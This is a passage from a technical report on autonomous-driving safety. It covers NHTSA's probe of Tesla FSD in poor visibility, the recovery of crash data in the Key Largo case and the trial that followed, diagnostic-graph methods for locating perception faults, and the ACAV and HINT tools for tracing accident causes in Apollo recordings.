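Both cases concern driver assistance rather than a full ADS. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) and its older Autopilot can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The driver may not notice that the software can no longer detect what is ahead, so safety depends heavily on the warning.

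### What a degradation detector should do

In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Glare, fog or dust can hide a car from a working camera, and a check for broken hardware would not detect the problem. Tesla added software to recognise when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 questions for Tesla, divides this job into intervals that a log could measure. NHTSA asks how long the software takes to recognise fog or glare once it comes into view, then to decide whether to keep driving, and to alert the driver. It also asks how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching off.

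A detector can miss a problem altogether, so that the log contains no alert and the car drives on as normal. It can also recognise the problem too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle hidden by dust. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 117 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.7 seconds at 70 mph. If the alert comes one second before impact, the driver can't stop in time, but a log that records only whether the detector worked will show a success.

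A more sensitive detector would catch more cases but also cause more false alarms, and drivers may learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong. NHTSA therefore asked for counts of both correct and false detections. It also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A driver who was looking away could have heard the old alert but not the new one, so a log should record the type of alert as well as its time.

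### The regulator's findings and Tesla's reply

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes in glare, fog or dust, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA notice that closed the first phase, reports nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA's 2024 notice of the same title shows that the person killed was a pedestrian.

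In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA calls this a concern but has not yet determined that there is a defect. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Its upgrade could provide the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

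Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA notified Tesla of a separate audit of late reports.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the updated detector might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been in the cars at the time. This is fairly weak evidence that the update works, because an earlier alert would "affect" a crash even if the driver still could not avoid it, and nobody outside Tesla can check the analysis. NHTSA reports no such benefit for the other six incidents. Its notice opening the new phase extends the concern to the updated detector and adds six recent incidents to examine. In March the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. A more convincing test would replay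 the recorded video from each crash through the old and new detectors and compare when each gave an alert.

Tesla has kept its detailed replies to NHTSA out of public view. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's first response confidential permanently, arguing that they would help competitors and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that a later answer has no public version. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight more reported incidents.

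Tesla's public statements are much more confident. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. It has also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In the July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked whether that post matches what the system can do in testing and on the road.

Tesla's answers to the letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including the data on individual crashes.

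### Why fleet records need consistent labels

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in parts of the period it was investigating.

Inconsistent labels could cause such a gap. Suppose four employees each review a different crash in which the car was driving into low sun, and they label the crashes "sun glare", "low sun", "camera washed out" and "rear-end collision". A search for "sun glare" finds only one of the four, and the company may report in good faith that it has had one such crash.

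Automatic labels are more consistent, but if the detector's own alert creates the label, a search will find the crashes in which the detector recognised the glare and miss the more important ones in which it didn't. In its July letter, NHTSA avoided this problem by asking for every crash in poor visibility, whether the car detected the conditions, a later review identified them or a consumer alleged them.

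"Engaged" needs a fixed definition too, because a driver may take over just before impact. Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised Tesla in a letter to NHTSA for counting a crash in its safety statistics only if FSD was active within five seconds of it, when NHTSA's standing order on crash reports uses 30 seconds. NHTSA's July request uses 15. A crash that happens ten seconds after the driver takes over therefore counts under both NHTSA definitions but not Tesla's. The office also argued that the statistics may omit severe crashes, because a car with a destroyed transmitter sends no data.

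To find out whether an update helped, analysts need these labels together with the software version in each car and the distance driven in similar conditions. If glare crashes fell from six to three after an update, the update might have worked, but the weather might also have been duller, or half the fleet might not have installed it. For each crash, NHTSA has asked which updates the car had, how many visibility alerts it gave on that drive and how long before the crash the last alert came. It has also asked for monthly mileage with FSD in use, but not for mileage in glare or fog, so even complete answers may not be enough to calculate a crash rate for those conditions.

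Outsiders have much less information. In its coverage of a crash in May 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla had blacked out the software version in the public record, so readers could not tell whether the car had been using Autopilot or FSD.

### Key Largo: what the snapshot held

Labels help only if someone can locate the recording itself. After a crash in Key Largo, Florida, that took more than five years.

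On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. He told police that he ran a stop sign, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The car crossed a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

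The airbags triggered what Tesla calls a collision snapshot. According to Electrek's account of the trial evidence, the car packed its camera video, messages from its internal network, crash-recorder data and other streams into a single file and sent it to Tesla within about three minutes. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that the video covered the five seconds before the airbags deployed. The file also held enough data to reconstruct what Autopilot had detected from frame to frame.

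An annotated video made from the snapshot shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 metres). Thadani and Siddiqui report these distances in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. At 62 mph, the speed Tesla gave in court filings, a car covers 52 metres in 1.9 seconds. Hard braking from that point would have removed most of the car's speed but probably would not have stopped the car in time. The driver had other cues, including the stop sign and a flashing red light.

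According to Kushner, Autopilot gave no forward collision warning and told McGee to take over only just before impact. The automatic emergency brakes did not engage. Tesla argued that McGee had disabled them by pressing the accelerator, but its representative testified that the brakes, as they worked in 2019, would not have engaged in this type of T-junction collision anyway. As in Tempe, the detected objects alone could not explain the lack of braking. The explanation also required the accelerator record and a description of the braking software's limits.

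### Two copies, and how one came back

Tesla's server automatically confirmed that it had received the snapshot, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. Marking a file this way usually removes only the reference to it, and the contents remain in storage until new data overwrites them.

About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and central display unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him a thumb drive and said the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer, but Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla withdrew this statement after finding evidence against it. Powering up the computer risked starting a software update that would overwrite the deleted snapshot. Kushner writes that the technician was used to handling damaged batteries and had no training in forensic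 data recovery.

David Shoemaker, an Autopilot manager at Tesla, testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server copy, most likely along with a large batch of other files. But according to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Both statements can be true only if another copy survived the deletion.

Tesla had given police a single forward-facing video, and its outside lawyers wrote to the plaintiffs that the data Tesla had received contained no snapshot. But Shoemaker also testified that Tesla receives either the complete package or nothing. If so, someone who knew how the upload worked could have concluded from the video in 2019 that the whole file had arrived.

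In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the computer from the Highway Patrol, which still had it in storage. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Tesla computers apart. Tesla proposed switching the computer on to see what it held, but he objected. That October, with Tesla's representatives present, he copied the contents directly from the memory chips while a forensic consultant checked each step. According to Kushner, this took five hours. The hacker found the deleted snapshot in the copy within minutes, along with log entries about its upload. The entries contain no information about the crash, but they confirmed that the car had sent the snapshot and that Tesla had received it.

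Koopman, the safety researcher, has described another possible source, a memory card behind the dashboard with data going back to the car's purchase. He speculates in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that the plaintiffs' expert used the card, but the two detailed accounts of the recovery describe a copy of the Autopilot computer's storage.

### Benavides v. Tesla

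The trial began in Miami in July 2025. This table separates the parties' claims from the court's decisions, based on reports by Thadani and Siddiqui and by Kushner.

| Question | Plaintiffs | Tesla | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible for the crash? | Tesla let Autopilot run on a road it was not designed for, and the car failed to warn McGee | McGee alone; no car available in 2019 could have prevented it | Jury: the car had a defect that was a legal cause of the harm; 33% of the fault was Tesla's and 67% McGee's |
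| What does the snapshot show? | The car detected the danger and gave no warning | An attentive driver had time to react | No separate ruling reported |
| Why did Tesla not produce the snapshot? | It hid the data deliberately | It was "clumsy" and believed it did not have the data | Judge: not enough evidence of intent, but Tesla must pay the costs of recovery |

On 1 August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Kushner attributes the verdict to the lack of any limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, poor monitoring of their attention and misleading marketing. The jury did not find that Autopilot's perception had failed. The missing data may also have influenced the jury. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a significant impact.

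Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and called the dispute over the data irrelevant. In July 2026 its appeal was pending before the federal appeals court for the 11th Circuit. The hacker says Tesla has tightened access to crash data so much that he could not recover a snapshot from a similar crash today.

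## Diagnostic graphs: working out which module failed from consistency tests

After the San Francisco crash, Exponent's engineers compared camera images with the taxi's recorded outputs frame by frame to find where perception had failed. A diagnostic graph automates part of this work while the vehicle is driving. Software compares the modules' outputs several times a second, and an algorithm uses their agreements and disagreements to work out which module probably failed.

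Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023) describe the method in full in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*. The method builds on 1967 work by Preparata, Metze and Chien, who studied computers whose processors test one another. They asked how many processors could fail before the test results no longer showed which ones had failed. Those processors all did the same calculation, but lidar and camera detectors do not, so perception engineers first have to decide what it means for the detectors' outputs to agree.

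### Modules, failure modes and tests

The method uses only each module's outputs. Engineers list the failure modes, which are the ways each module and each output can go wrong. For example, a system with a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion module has six failure modes, because either detector may receive data unlike anything in its training set, fusion may match the wrong objects, and any of the three object lists may be missing an object.

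The fault vector has one entry for each failure mode, which is 1 if the failure mode is occurring ("active") and 0 if it isn't. If the first three entries are for the lidar, camera and fusion modules, and the last three are for their outputs in the same order, then (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) means that the camera detector has received unfamiliar data and its object list is wrong.

Nobody can observe this vector while the car is driving, so the monitor infers it from diagnostic tests, which pass or fail. Each test has a scope, which is the set of failure modes it checks. A test that compares the lidar and camera lists covers the failure modes of both, so a failed result does not show which list is wrong. The results of all the tests form a second vector, the syndrome, with 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail.

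The diagnostic graph joins the two vectors by connecting each test to the failure modes in its scope. It also contains known relations, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong. The monitor depends on these relations to identify a failed module, because most tests check only outputs.

The meaning of a pass depends on the type of test. An ideal test, which Antonante and colleagues call a deterministic OR, fails whenever anything in its scope is wrong. But two detectors trained on similar data may give the same wrong label, and a test that compares them will then pass. A Weak-OR test allows for this. It always fails if some of the things it compares are wrong and others are right, but it may pass if all of them are wrong. A Weaker-OR test may pass whenever anything is wrong, so only a fail is reliable.

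### The fewest faults that explain the results

Suppose that three outputs, A, B and C, each give the position of the same pedestrian, and that the monitor compares them in pairs.

| Wrong outputs | A and B | A and C | B and C | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |
| C | Pass | Fail | Fail | C |
| A and B, in the same way | Pass | Fail | Fail | C |
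| A and B, in different ways | Fail | Fail | Fail | Any two of the three |
| All three, in the same way | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |

The deterministic algorithm searches for the smallest set of active failure modes that is consistent with the test results and the known relations. Let *a* be 1 if A is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define *b* and *c* in the same way. If the tests of A against C and B against C fail, each of those pairs must contain at least one wrong output. The algorithm therefore minimises

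*a* + *b* + *c*, subject to *a* + *c* ≥ 1 and *b* + *c* ≥ 1.

The solution is *c* = 1, with *a* and *b* at zero. This is correct if only C is wrong. If A and B are wrong in the same way and C is right, the test results are identical, so the algorithm still identifies C as faulty.

Preferring the explanation with fewer faults is reasonable if faults are rare and unrelated. If each output is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, C will be the only wrong output 99 times as often as A and B will be the only two wrong outputs. A and B would also have to be wrong in the same way to produce the same test results as a fault in C.

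In a real graph, the same search covers tens or hundreds of failure modes. Problems of this type can take very long to solve in the worst case, but a standard integer-programming solver works well on graphs of this size.

### How many faults the tests can tell apart

A graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify exactly which failure modes are active, provided that no more than κ are active. This means that no two different sets of up to κ failure modes can produce the same results. The graph's diagnosability is the largest κ for which this holds.

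With Weak-OR tests, the three-output example has a diagnosability of 1, because the pattern of test results always differs depending on which single output is wrong, but two wrong outputs can produce the same pattern as one. Ideal tests would not raise the diagnosability, because all three tests would fail whichever two outputs were wrong. With Weaker-OR tests, it falls to 0, because every test may pass even when an output is wrong.

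For Weak-OR tests that each compare two failure modes, Antonante and colleagues give three conditions that together guarantee κ-diagnosability in a graph with *N* failure modes:

- κ is at most (*N* − 1)/2, so the active failure modes are always a minority.
- Every failure mode is in the scope of at least κ tests.
- For each whole number *q* from 0 to κ − 1, any group of *N* − 2κ + *q* failure modes shares tests with more than *q* failure modes outside the group.

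With three outputs and κ = 1, the last condition requires only that each output share a test with at least one other output. An engineer can check all three conditions before the vehicle drives.

Tests that compare outputs over time add information. For example, an obstacle should not vanish while it is still in view. If the software classes an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, the probability should stay above 0.6 for the next five frames. A similar test for class changes would have failed repeatedly in Tempe.

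In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021) fed false GPS readings to Apollo, the open-source driving system, for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. Their monitor detected the problem in every test but never identified the faulty parts using results from a single moment. With results from two successive moments, it identified them 46 percent of the time. The false readings had also corrupted the car's fused position estimate, so there were two faults in a graph that could reliably identify only one.

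### Adding probabilities

None of these deterministic tests allows for false alarms, which real tests produce. The probabilistic version gives each failure mode a prior probability and each test a chance of missing an active failure mode or raising a false alarm. It combines these in a factor graph, which scores a possible fault vector by multiplying the probabilities that the tests and relations assign to it. The algorithm then searches for the highest-scoring fault vector. An exact search can be slow, so Antonante and colleagues use belief propagation, an approximate method.

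Their main formula for a test, the Noisy-OR, uses two numbers for each failure mode in the test's scope: *d*, the chance that the mode makes the test fail when it is active, and *e*, the chance of a false alarm when it is inactive. The probability that the test passes is the product of (1 − *d*) for each active mode and (1 − *e*) for each inactive one.

In the three-output example, suppose again that each output is wrong 1 percent of the time and *d* is 0.9, and that the tests of A against C and B against C fail. If *e* is 0.02, a wrong C is about five times as likely as two false alarms. If *e* is 0.05, two false alarms become slightly more likely, and the algorithm reports no fault. The diagnosis can therefore depend on fairly small differences in the tests' reliability.

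The formula is a poor fit when detectors tend to make the same mistakes. With *e* at 0.02, a test passes about 10 percent of the time if one of its two outputs is wrong, but only 1 percent of the time if both are. Agreement therefore counts as strong evidence against a double fault, even though two detectors that fail in the same way would agree. The framework accepts other formulas, and a designer who expects shared errors should probably use one.

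The learned version uses a graph neural network with a node for every failure mode and every test result. It connects the nodes that share a test or a known relation. Each node holds a short list of numbers, which initially represents the test's result or how often the failure mode was active in the training data. In each round, every node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. After several rounds, a final layer classifies each failure mode as active or inactive.

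All three versions need experts to list the failure modes, write the tests and draw the graph. The deterministic version needs nothing else. The factor graph also needs probabilities, which Antonante and colleagues learned from examples with a known fault vector, though a designer could set some by hand. The neural network requires such examples, and its answers are harder to explain. A simulator can supply the examples because it tracks the true position of every object. For real drives, one option is to run slower perception software afterwards, which can use later frames as well as earlier ones.

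### The experiments on Apollo

Antonante and colleagues tried the three versions on Apollo 7 in LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator. Lidar, camera and radar each had their own obstacle detector, and a fusion module combined the results. This gave four lists of obstacles, which made six pairs to compare.

Each pair had three tests, which covered only the area near the road that both sensors could see. The misdetection test failed if the lists contained different numbers of obstacles. The software then matched obstacles between the lists. The misposition test failed if two matched obstacles were at least 2.5 metres apart, and the misclassification test failed if their classes differed. All 18 tests ran every 0.3 seconds.

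The ten scenarios included a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck, a cyclist at a junction and two turkeys that walked into the road. The researchers varied the weather and the time of day. They collected 1,650 sets of test results and used 80 percent for training.

They compared their algorithms with two simple rules. One marks everything in the scope of a failed test as faulty. The other marks whichever module is lower in a fixed ranking of reliability, which runs from radar at the top through fusion and lidar to camera. The table gives results for tests from a single moment and includes GraphSAGE, the most accurate of four neural networks overall.

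| Method | Outputs: localisation accuracy | Modules: localisation accuracy | Fault detection accuracy | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.79 |
| Neural network (GraphSAGE) | 96.5% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 0.59 |
| Fewest faults | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% | 3.25 |
| Fixed ranking | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% | 0.10 |
| Blame everything | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 0.10 |

The factor graph was best at identifying wrong outputs, but the fixed ranking was better at identifying faulty modules, which is usually what a developer or investigator wants to know. When the researchers added tests across two successive moments, the factor graph reached 83.7 percent on modules and overtook the ranking, which fell to 82.7 percent. The fewest-faults algorithm fell from 83.2 to 80.1 percent.

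These accuracy figures make localisation look easier than it was. Most failure modes are inactive most of the time, so a monitor can score well by rarely reporting a failure. In a scenario with a stationary car in the lane, two of the neural networks found none of the module faults and still had an accuracy of 87 percent. When the factor graph reported an active failure mode, it was right 85 percent of the time (its precision), but it found only 67 percent of the active failure modes (its recall). In one scenario with a school bus at a junction, it found only 3 percent of the module faults.

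The simple rules and the fewest-faults algorithm were better at detecting faults than the factor graph, which sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. A vehicle could raise an alarm whenever a test fails, then use the factor graph to find the source.

The theoretical guarantees behind these results are weak. Apollo's graph has a diagnosability of 5 with ideal tests, 3 with Weak-OR tests and 0 with Weaker-OR tests. The fewest-faults algorithm assumed Weaker-OR tests in the experiments, so it had no guarantee. Even a diagnosability of 3 is limited, because the graph counts a wrong output and the module that produced it as separate failure modes. If two detectors miss the same pedestrian, four failure modes are active. The two detectors agree with each other, the other two lists may also agree, and the tests cannot show which pair is right.

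Antonante and colleagues give a statistical guarantee for the factor graph and the neural networks. With probability 1 − δ, the expected number of wrong answers per set of test results is at most the average on *n* labelled sets plus a margin of *N*√(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)), where *N* is the number of failure modes. Apollo's graph has 16 failure modes, so the margin is about 1.7 wrong answers at 95 percent confidence with the 165 sets in the test data. The guarantee is loose, because the factor graph made only about 1.1 wrong answers per set.

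It also assumes that the labelled sets are independent and resemble future driving. The researchers divided their data at random, so two sets recorded 0.3 seconds apart could be split between the training and test data. This may make the methods that learn from examples look better than they are.

About half the training data contained a failure, but failures should be much rarer on the road. Most of the methods detected faults with a precision above 90 percent and a recall above 80 percent. Suppose a monitor with exactly 90 percent precision and 80 percent recall on such data is used in a car where failures are present only 1 percent of the time. If it catches the same share of failures and gives false alarms at the same rate, only about one alarm in twelve will be correct.

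Even with test results from two moments, the factor graph took only 2.5 milliseconds to run according to the paper's table, or 3.8 according to its text. The 0.3-second interval between rounds of tests adds far more delay.

### Would the alarms have prevented crashes?

In the 2021 study, Antonante and colleagues recreated a crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck. They ran 40 simulations, half of them with a truck in Apollo's lane, and Apollo crashed 14 times. Their monitor rated a disagreement as critical if it concerned an object in the car's lane. On average, the monitor detected the failure about four seconds before impact.

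Depending on the conditions, between 91.5 and 100 percent of the critical alarms were correct, meaning that a collision was less than 20 seconds away. Some false alarms occurred when Apollo mistook patches of wet road for obstacles. These percentages don't show how many of the 14 crashes had an alarm in time, but the researchers write that the monitor would have prevented nearly all of them. The monitor also raised many less serious alarms that weren't followed by a collision, especially in traffic.

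The 2023 study added a scenario that was not in the algorithms' training data, in which a deer crosses the road. Radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so a test failed and the factor graph correctly identified the camera's output as faulty. This happened 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 metres per second (30 km/h) and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the average warning time was 7.5 seconds, with no false alarms.

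In both studies the simulated collisions still happened, because the monitor only reports faults. The researchers inferred from the warning time that the car could have stopped. That inference is convincing for the deer at low speed. Assuming a steady speed, the alarm came when the car was about 61 metres from the deer. At 70 mph (113 km/h), braking at the same rate would take about 82 metres, so the car would need an earlier alarm.

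### Choosing movements that separate the faults

Comparing sensors requires more than one, but Han and colleagues developed a method that works with a single camera by comparing test results with predictions. For each possible fault, the method predicts what the tests would show now if that fault were present.

Their example is a simulated spacecraft that uses a camera to find its position relative to an asteroid. The possible faults are rapid rotation of the view, a damaged lens and lighting so extreme that surface features disappear. Six tests measure properties such as the number of recognisable surface points and the sharpness of the image, and each gives a number instead of a pass or fail. The researchers simulate 30 variations of each fault to predict the range of test results for the spacecraft's current position and movement.

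The method starts with a probability for each fault. After every observation, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by how likely the results would be under that fault and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. If lens damage and poor lighting start out equally likely, and the results are three times as likely with a damaged lens, the probabilities become 75 and 25 percent. If the results are equally likely with either fault, taking more pictures doesn't change the probabilities.

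The active version of the method gets around this by turning the spacecraft. It scores each possible movement by how far the predicted results under each fault differ from the results with no fault and from those under the other faults. Faults that currently seem more likely count for more, and the score falls if the movement would take the spacecraft too far from its planned path. A tree search then looks for the sequence of movements with the best score.

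With severe faults, every method tested found the right cause within 0.4 seconds, including one with fixed thresholds. With mild faults, only the active method identified all three. The passive version, which never turns the spacecraft, missed the mild rotation fault, and random turns worked less well than chosen ones. This is promising, but the comparison covered just three simulated faults at two levels of severity.

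The method also assumes that only one fault is present at a time, and its predictions depend on knowing where the asteroid's surface points are. A car on a city street has no such map of everything in view. It also can't swerve to check its camera, though it might slow down or wait to observe the scene again. The method is a reason for log designers to store the vehicle's position, movement and control commands alongside the test results, because the same result can be normal in one view and suspicious in another.

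### Faults with a common cause

The deer scenario also shows how a diagnostic graph can fail. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and camera detectors both missed it, so their lists agreed, the tests passed, and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. Antonante and colleagues suggest a better test that treats an obstacle as unlikely to have disappeared just because it has left a sensor's view.

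Researchers disagree about how common such shared errors are. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that different sensors' errors are approximately independent. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in it, while lidar may detect objects that aren't there. Their safety argument relies on this assumption, because without it they would have to test a system for more than a billion hours.

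*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), however, reports preliminary results in which neural networks could not be relied on to make independent errors, even with different sources of data. The findings do not apply directly to sensors as different as camera, lidar and radar. The physical argument for independent errors is fairly strong for the sensors themselves, but it does not cover the networks that interpret their data. For example, two networks may both miss a rare animal because neither was trained on it.

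Other common causes lie between the sensors and fusion. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a calibration fault shifts positions while every sensor still appears healthy, and that frozen or late frames corrupt the data before fusion. If a calibration fault shifts positions by less than 2.5 metres, Apollo's misposition test will pass. A larger shift will make the test fail, but the graph has no failure mode for calibration, so the algorithm will attribute the failure to a module that may be working correctly.

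A common cause also makes it less reliable to prefer the explanation with the fewest faults. In the three-output example, suppose that A and B come from two networks that use the same camera, and dirt on its lens makes both wrong in the same way 1 percent of the time. This shared fault is about as likely as a fault in C alone, so the algorithm will choose the wrong explanation in about half of these cases. A designer can add a dirty lens as a separate failure mode with its own test, but must think of it in advance. An attacker may also make two sensors agree on purpose, so consistency checks meant to detect attacks need to allow for this.

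### The cost of designing tests

Apollo's tests caught from 38 percent of failures in the turkey scenario to 76 percent in the overturned truck scenario. No algorithm that relies on these results can fully make up for so many missed failures, so better tests would probably help more than a better algorithm.

Even a simple test can misidentify a fault. Suppose the lidar detects a pedestrian, while the camera detector misses her and reports a traffic cone that isn't there, 10 metres away. Both lists contain one obstacle, so the misdetection test passes. The software then matches the pedestrian to the cone, and the misposition test fails. The monitor therefore reports a position error instead of a missed pedestrian and a false detection.

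The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of lists. Four lists make six pairs, but the 12 streams of detections that Autoware's tracker accepts would make 66, or 198 tests at three per pair. Many of these tests would add little. Antonante and colleagues suggest starting with a few tests that cover the most failure modes and adding others only if they raise diagnosability.

Designers can also draw the graph wrongly. If they connect a test to a failure mode that doesn't affect it, training can reduce the weight of that connection to almost nothing. A missing connection is harder to notice, so the researchers recommend including doubtful connections and letting training filter them out. Training requires labelled examples, which removes one advantage of the deterministic version.

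The test results take little space to store. Eighteen passes or fails every 0.3 seconds come to 60 bits per second, or about 27 kilobytes an hour before timestamps. But anyone who later wants to try a better test will also need the object lists and their capture times. Even after a diagnosis identifies the camera detector as faulty, the detector's developers still have to find the defect, so *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses consistency checks between modules only as a first step towards finding the faulty source code.

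## From an accident recording to its cause: ACAV and HINT

A diagnostic graph may show that a detector failed, but engineers investigating a crash also need to know whether that failure caused the collision and which code produced it. The recording contains thousands of messages from modules that ran many times a second. Shaw and colleagues point out that feedback makes the cause hard to find, because each output affects how the car moves and therefore what its sensors measure next.

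Two research tools automate parts of the search for an accident's cause. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that searches recordings from Apollo for the events that caused a collision. HINT, described in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, traces a failure to a place in Apollo's source code. Both analyse a recording without running the drive again. Their developers tested both tools on faults in prediction and planning, and HINT also on faults in control. They tested neither on faults in perception.

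### Finding the frames that matter

ACAV divides a recording into frames of 0.08 seconds. Modules publish at different rates, so if a module published nothing during a frame, ACAV copies its last message into that frame. This makes the frames easy to compare, but finding out how old the data was requires the original timestamps.

ACAV describes each frame with three groups of features. The map features include whether the car is within 5 metres of a junction, crosswalk or stop sign. The perception and prediction features list the road users that the car is near or approaching, and those that the prediction module has labelled "caution" or "ignore". The planning features include the current driving decision and whether the car is keeping a safe distance.

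ACAV starts a new segment of the recording when the planning features change or when both of the other groups change at once, because planning counts double. It then works backwards from the crash and discards any segment in which more than 80 percent of frames are uneventful. A frame is uneventful if the car is not near a junction, crosswalk, stop sign or other road user and prediction has labelled nobody "caution" or "ignore".

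Among the remaining frames, ACAV marks the safety-critical ones using rules based on California's driver handbook and traffic laws. For example, it treats a decision to overtake at a junction or on a crosswalk as improper. It focuses on road users closer than the distance the car would cover in three seconds at its current speed.

On 110 accident recordings, this procedure removed 62 percent of the material before the crash and kept 94 percent of the safety-critical frames. Keeping only the last 8 seconds would have removed 54 percent of the material and kept 83 percent of the critical frames. The last 16 seconds contained 91 percent of them. A short ring buffer would therefore have lost some of the evidence, at least by ACAV's own definition of a critical frame.

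### Which earlier event led to the collision

For each critical frame, ACAV compares the car's planned motion with that of the other road users. It draws a graph of distance along the car's path against time. The car's plan appears as a curve, and a road user that blocks part of the path for a time appears as a rectangle.

Suppose the car plans to drive at a steady 10 metres per second, and the prediction module expects a cyclist to block the stretch from 20 to 25 metres ahead between seconds 4 and 6. The plan appears safe because the car will have left that stretch by second 2.5. If the cyclist arrives at second 2 instead, the car will hit her.

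ACAV uses later frames of the same recording to determine when the cyclist actually arrived. It then draws a second rectangle for her true motion and checks which rectangles the curve crosses. The checks run in a fixed order, and each requires particular fields in the log.

| Check | Fields it needs | Cause that ACAV reports |
|---|---|---|
| Did prediction label the road user "ignore"? | Priority label for each object | Wrong priority prediction |
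| Does the plan avoid the predicted rectangle but cross the true one? | Predicted path, later positions, planned path and speed | Wrong trajectory prediction |
| Did a risky decision, such as overtaking, lead the plan into a rectangle? | Driving decision for each object | Wrong behavioural planning |
| Was the decision reasonable but the planned speed unsafe? | Planned path and speed | Wrong motion planning |
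| Was the plan safe, but the car did not follow it? | Planned path and the car's actual positions | Vehicle out of control |

When the researchers tried ACAV on Autoware, they found no field for an object's priority or for the driving decision. They filled both with default values, so ACAV could report only three of the five causes. These two fields would take up little space in a log compared with images.

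In one published example, Apollo overtook a vehicle at a junction in simulation. ACAV cut the recording from 17 seconds to 4. It found that, 3.5 seconds before the collision, the prediction module had given a second vehicle the wrong priority and the planning module had wrongly decided to overtake the first. By the time the prediction was correct, the car was travelling at 39 km/h, less than 14 metres from the second vehicle. Apollo decided to yield, but it had too little room, and the car also skidded.

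ACAV reports all of these as causal events, but it does not test whether the collision would still have happened without one of them. For example, if the slippery road limited braking to 4 m/s², the car would have needed about 15 metres to stop. On a dry road, braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed only about 8 metres. The late prediction and the skidding may therefore both have been necessary for the crash.

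The comparison also treats the other road user's recorded motion as fixed. A driver who sees the car coming may brake or swerve, and would have moved differently if the car had followed a different plan. The later frames show what the driver did on this occasion, which a good prediction made several seconds earlier may not have matched.

### What ACAV's accuracy figures measure

Sun and colleagues obtained their 110 recordings from a testing program that generated traffic situations in a simulator for two days. They left out accidents in which another vehicle hit the car from behind or the car had already reached its destination. ACAV found at least one causal event in 103 of the 110 recordings, or 94 percent. The other seven contained only minor scrapes.

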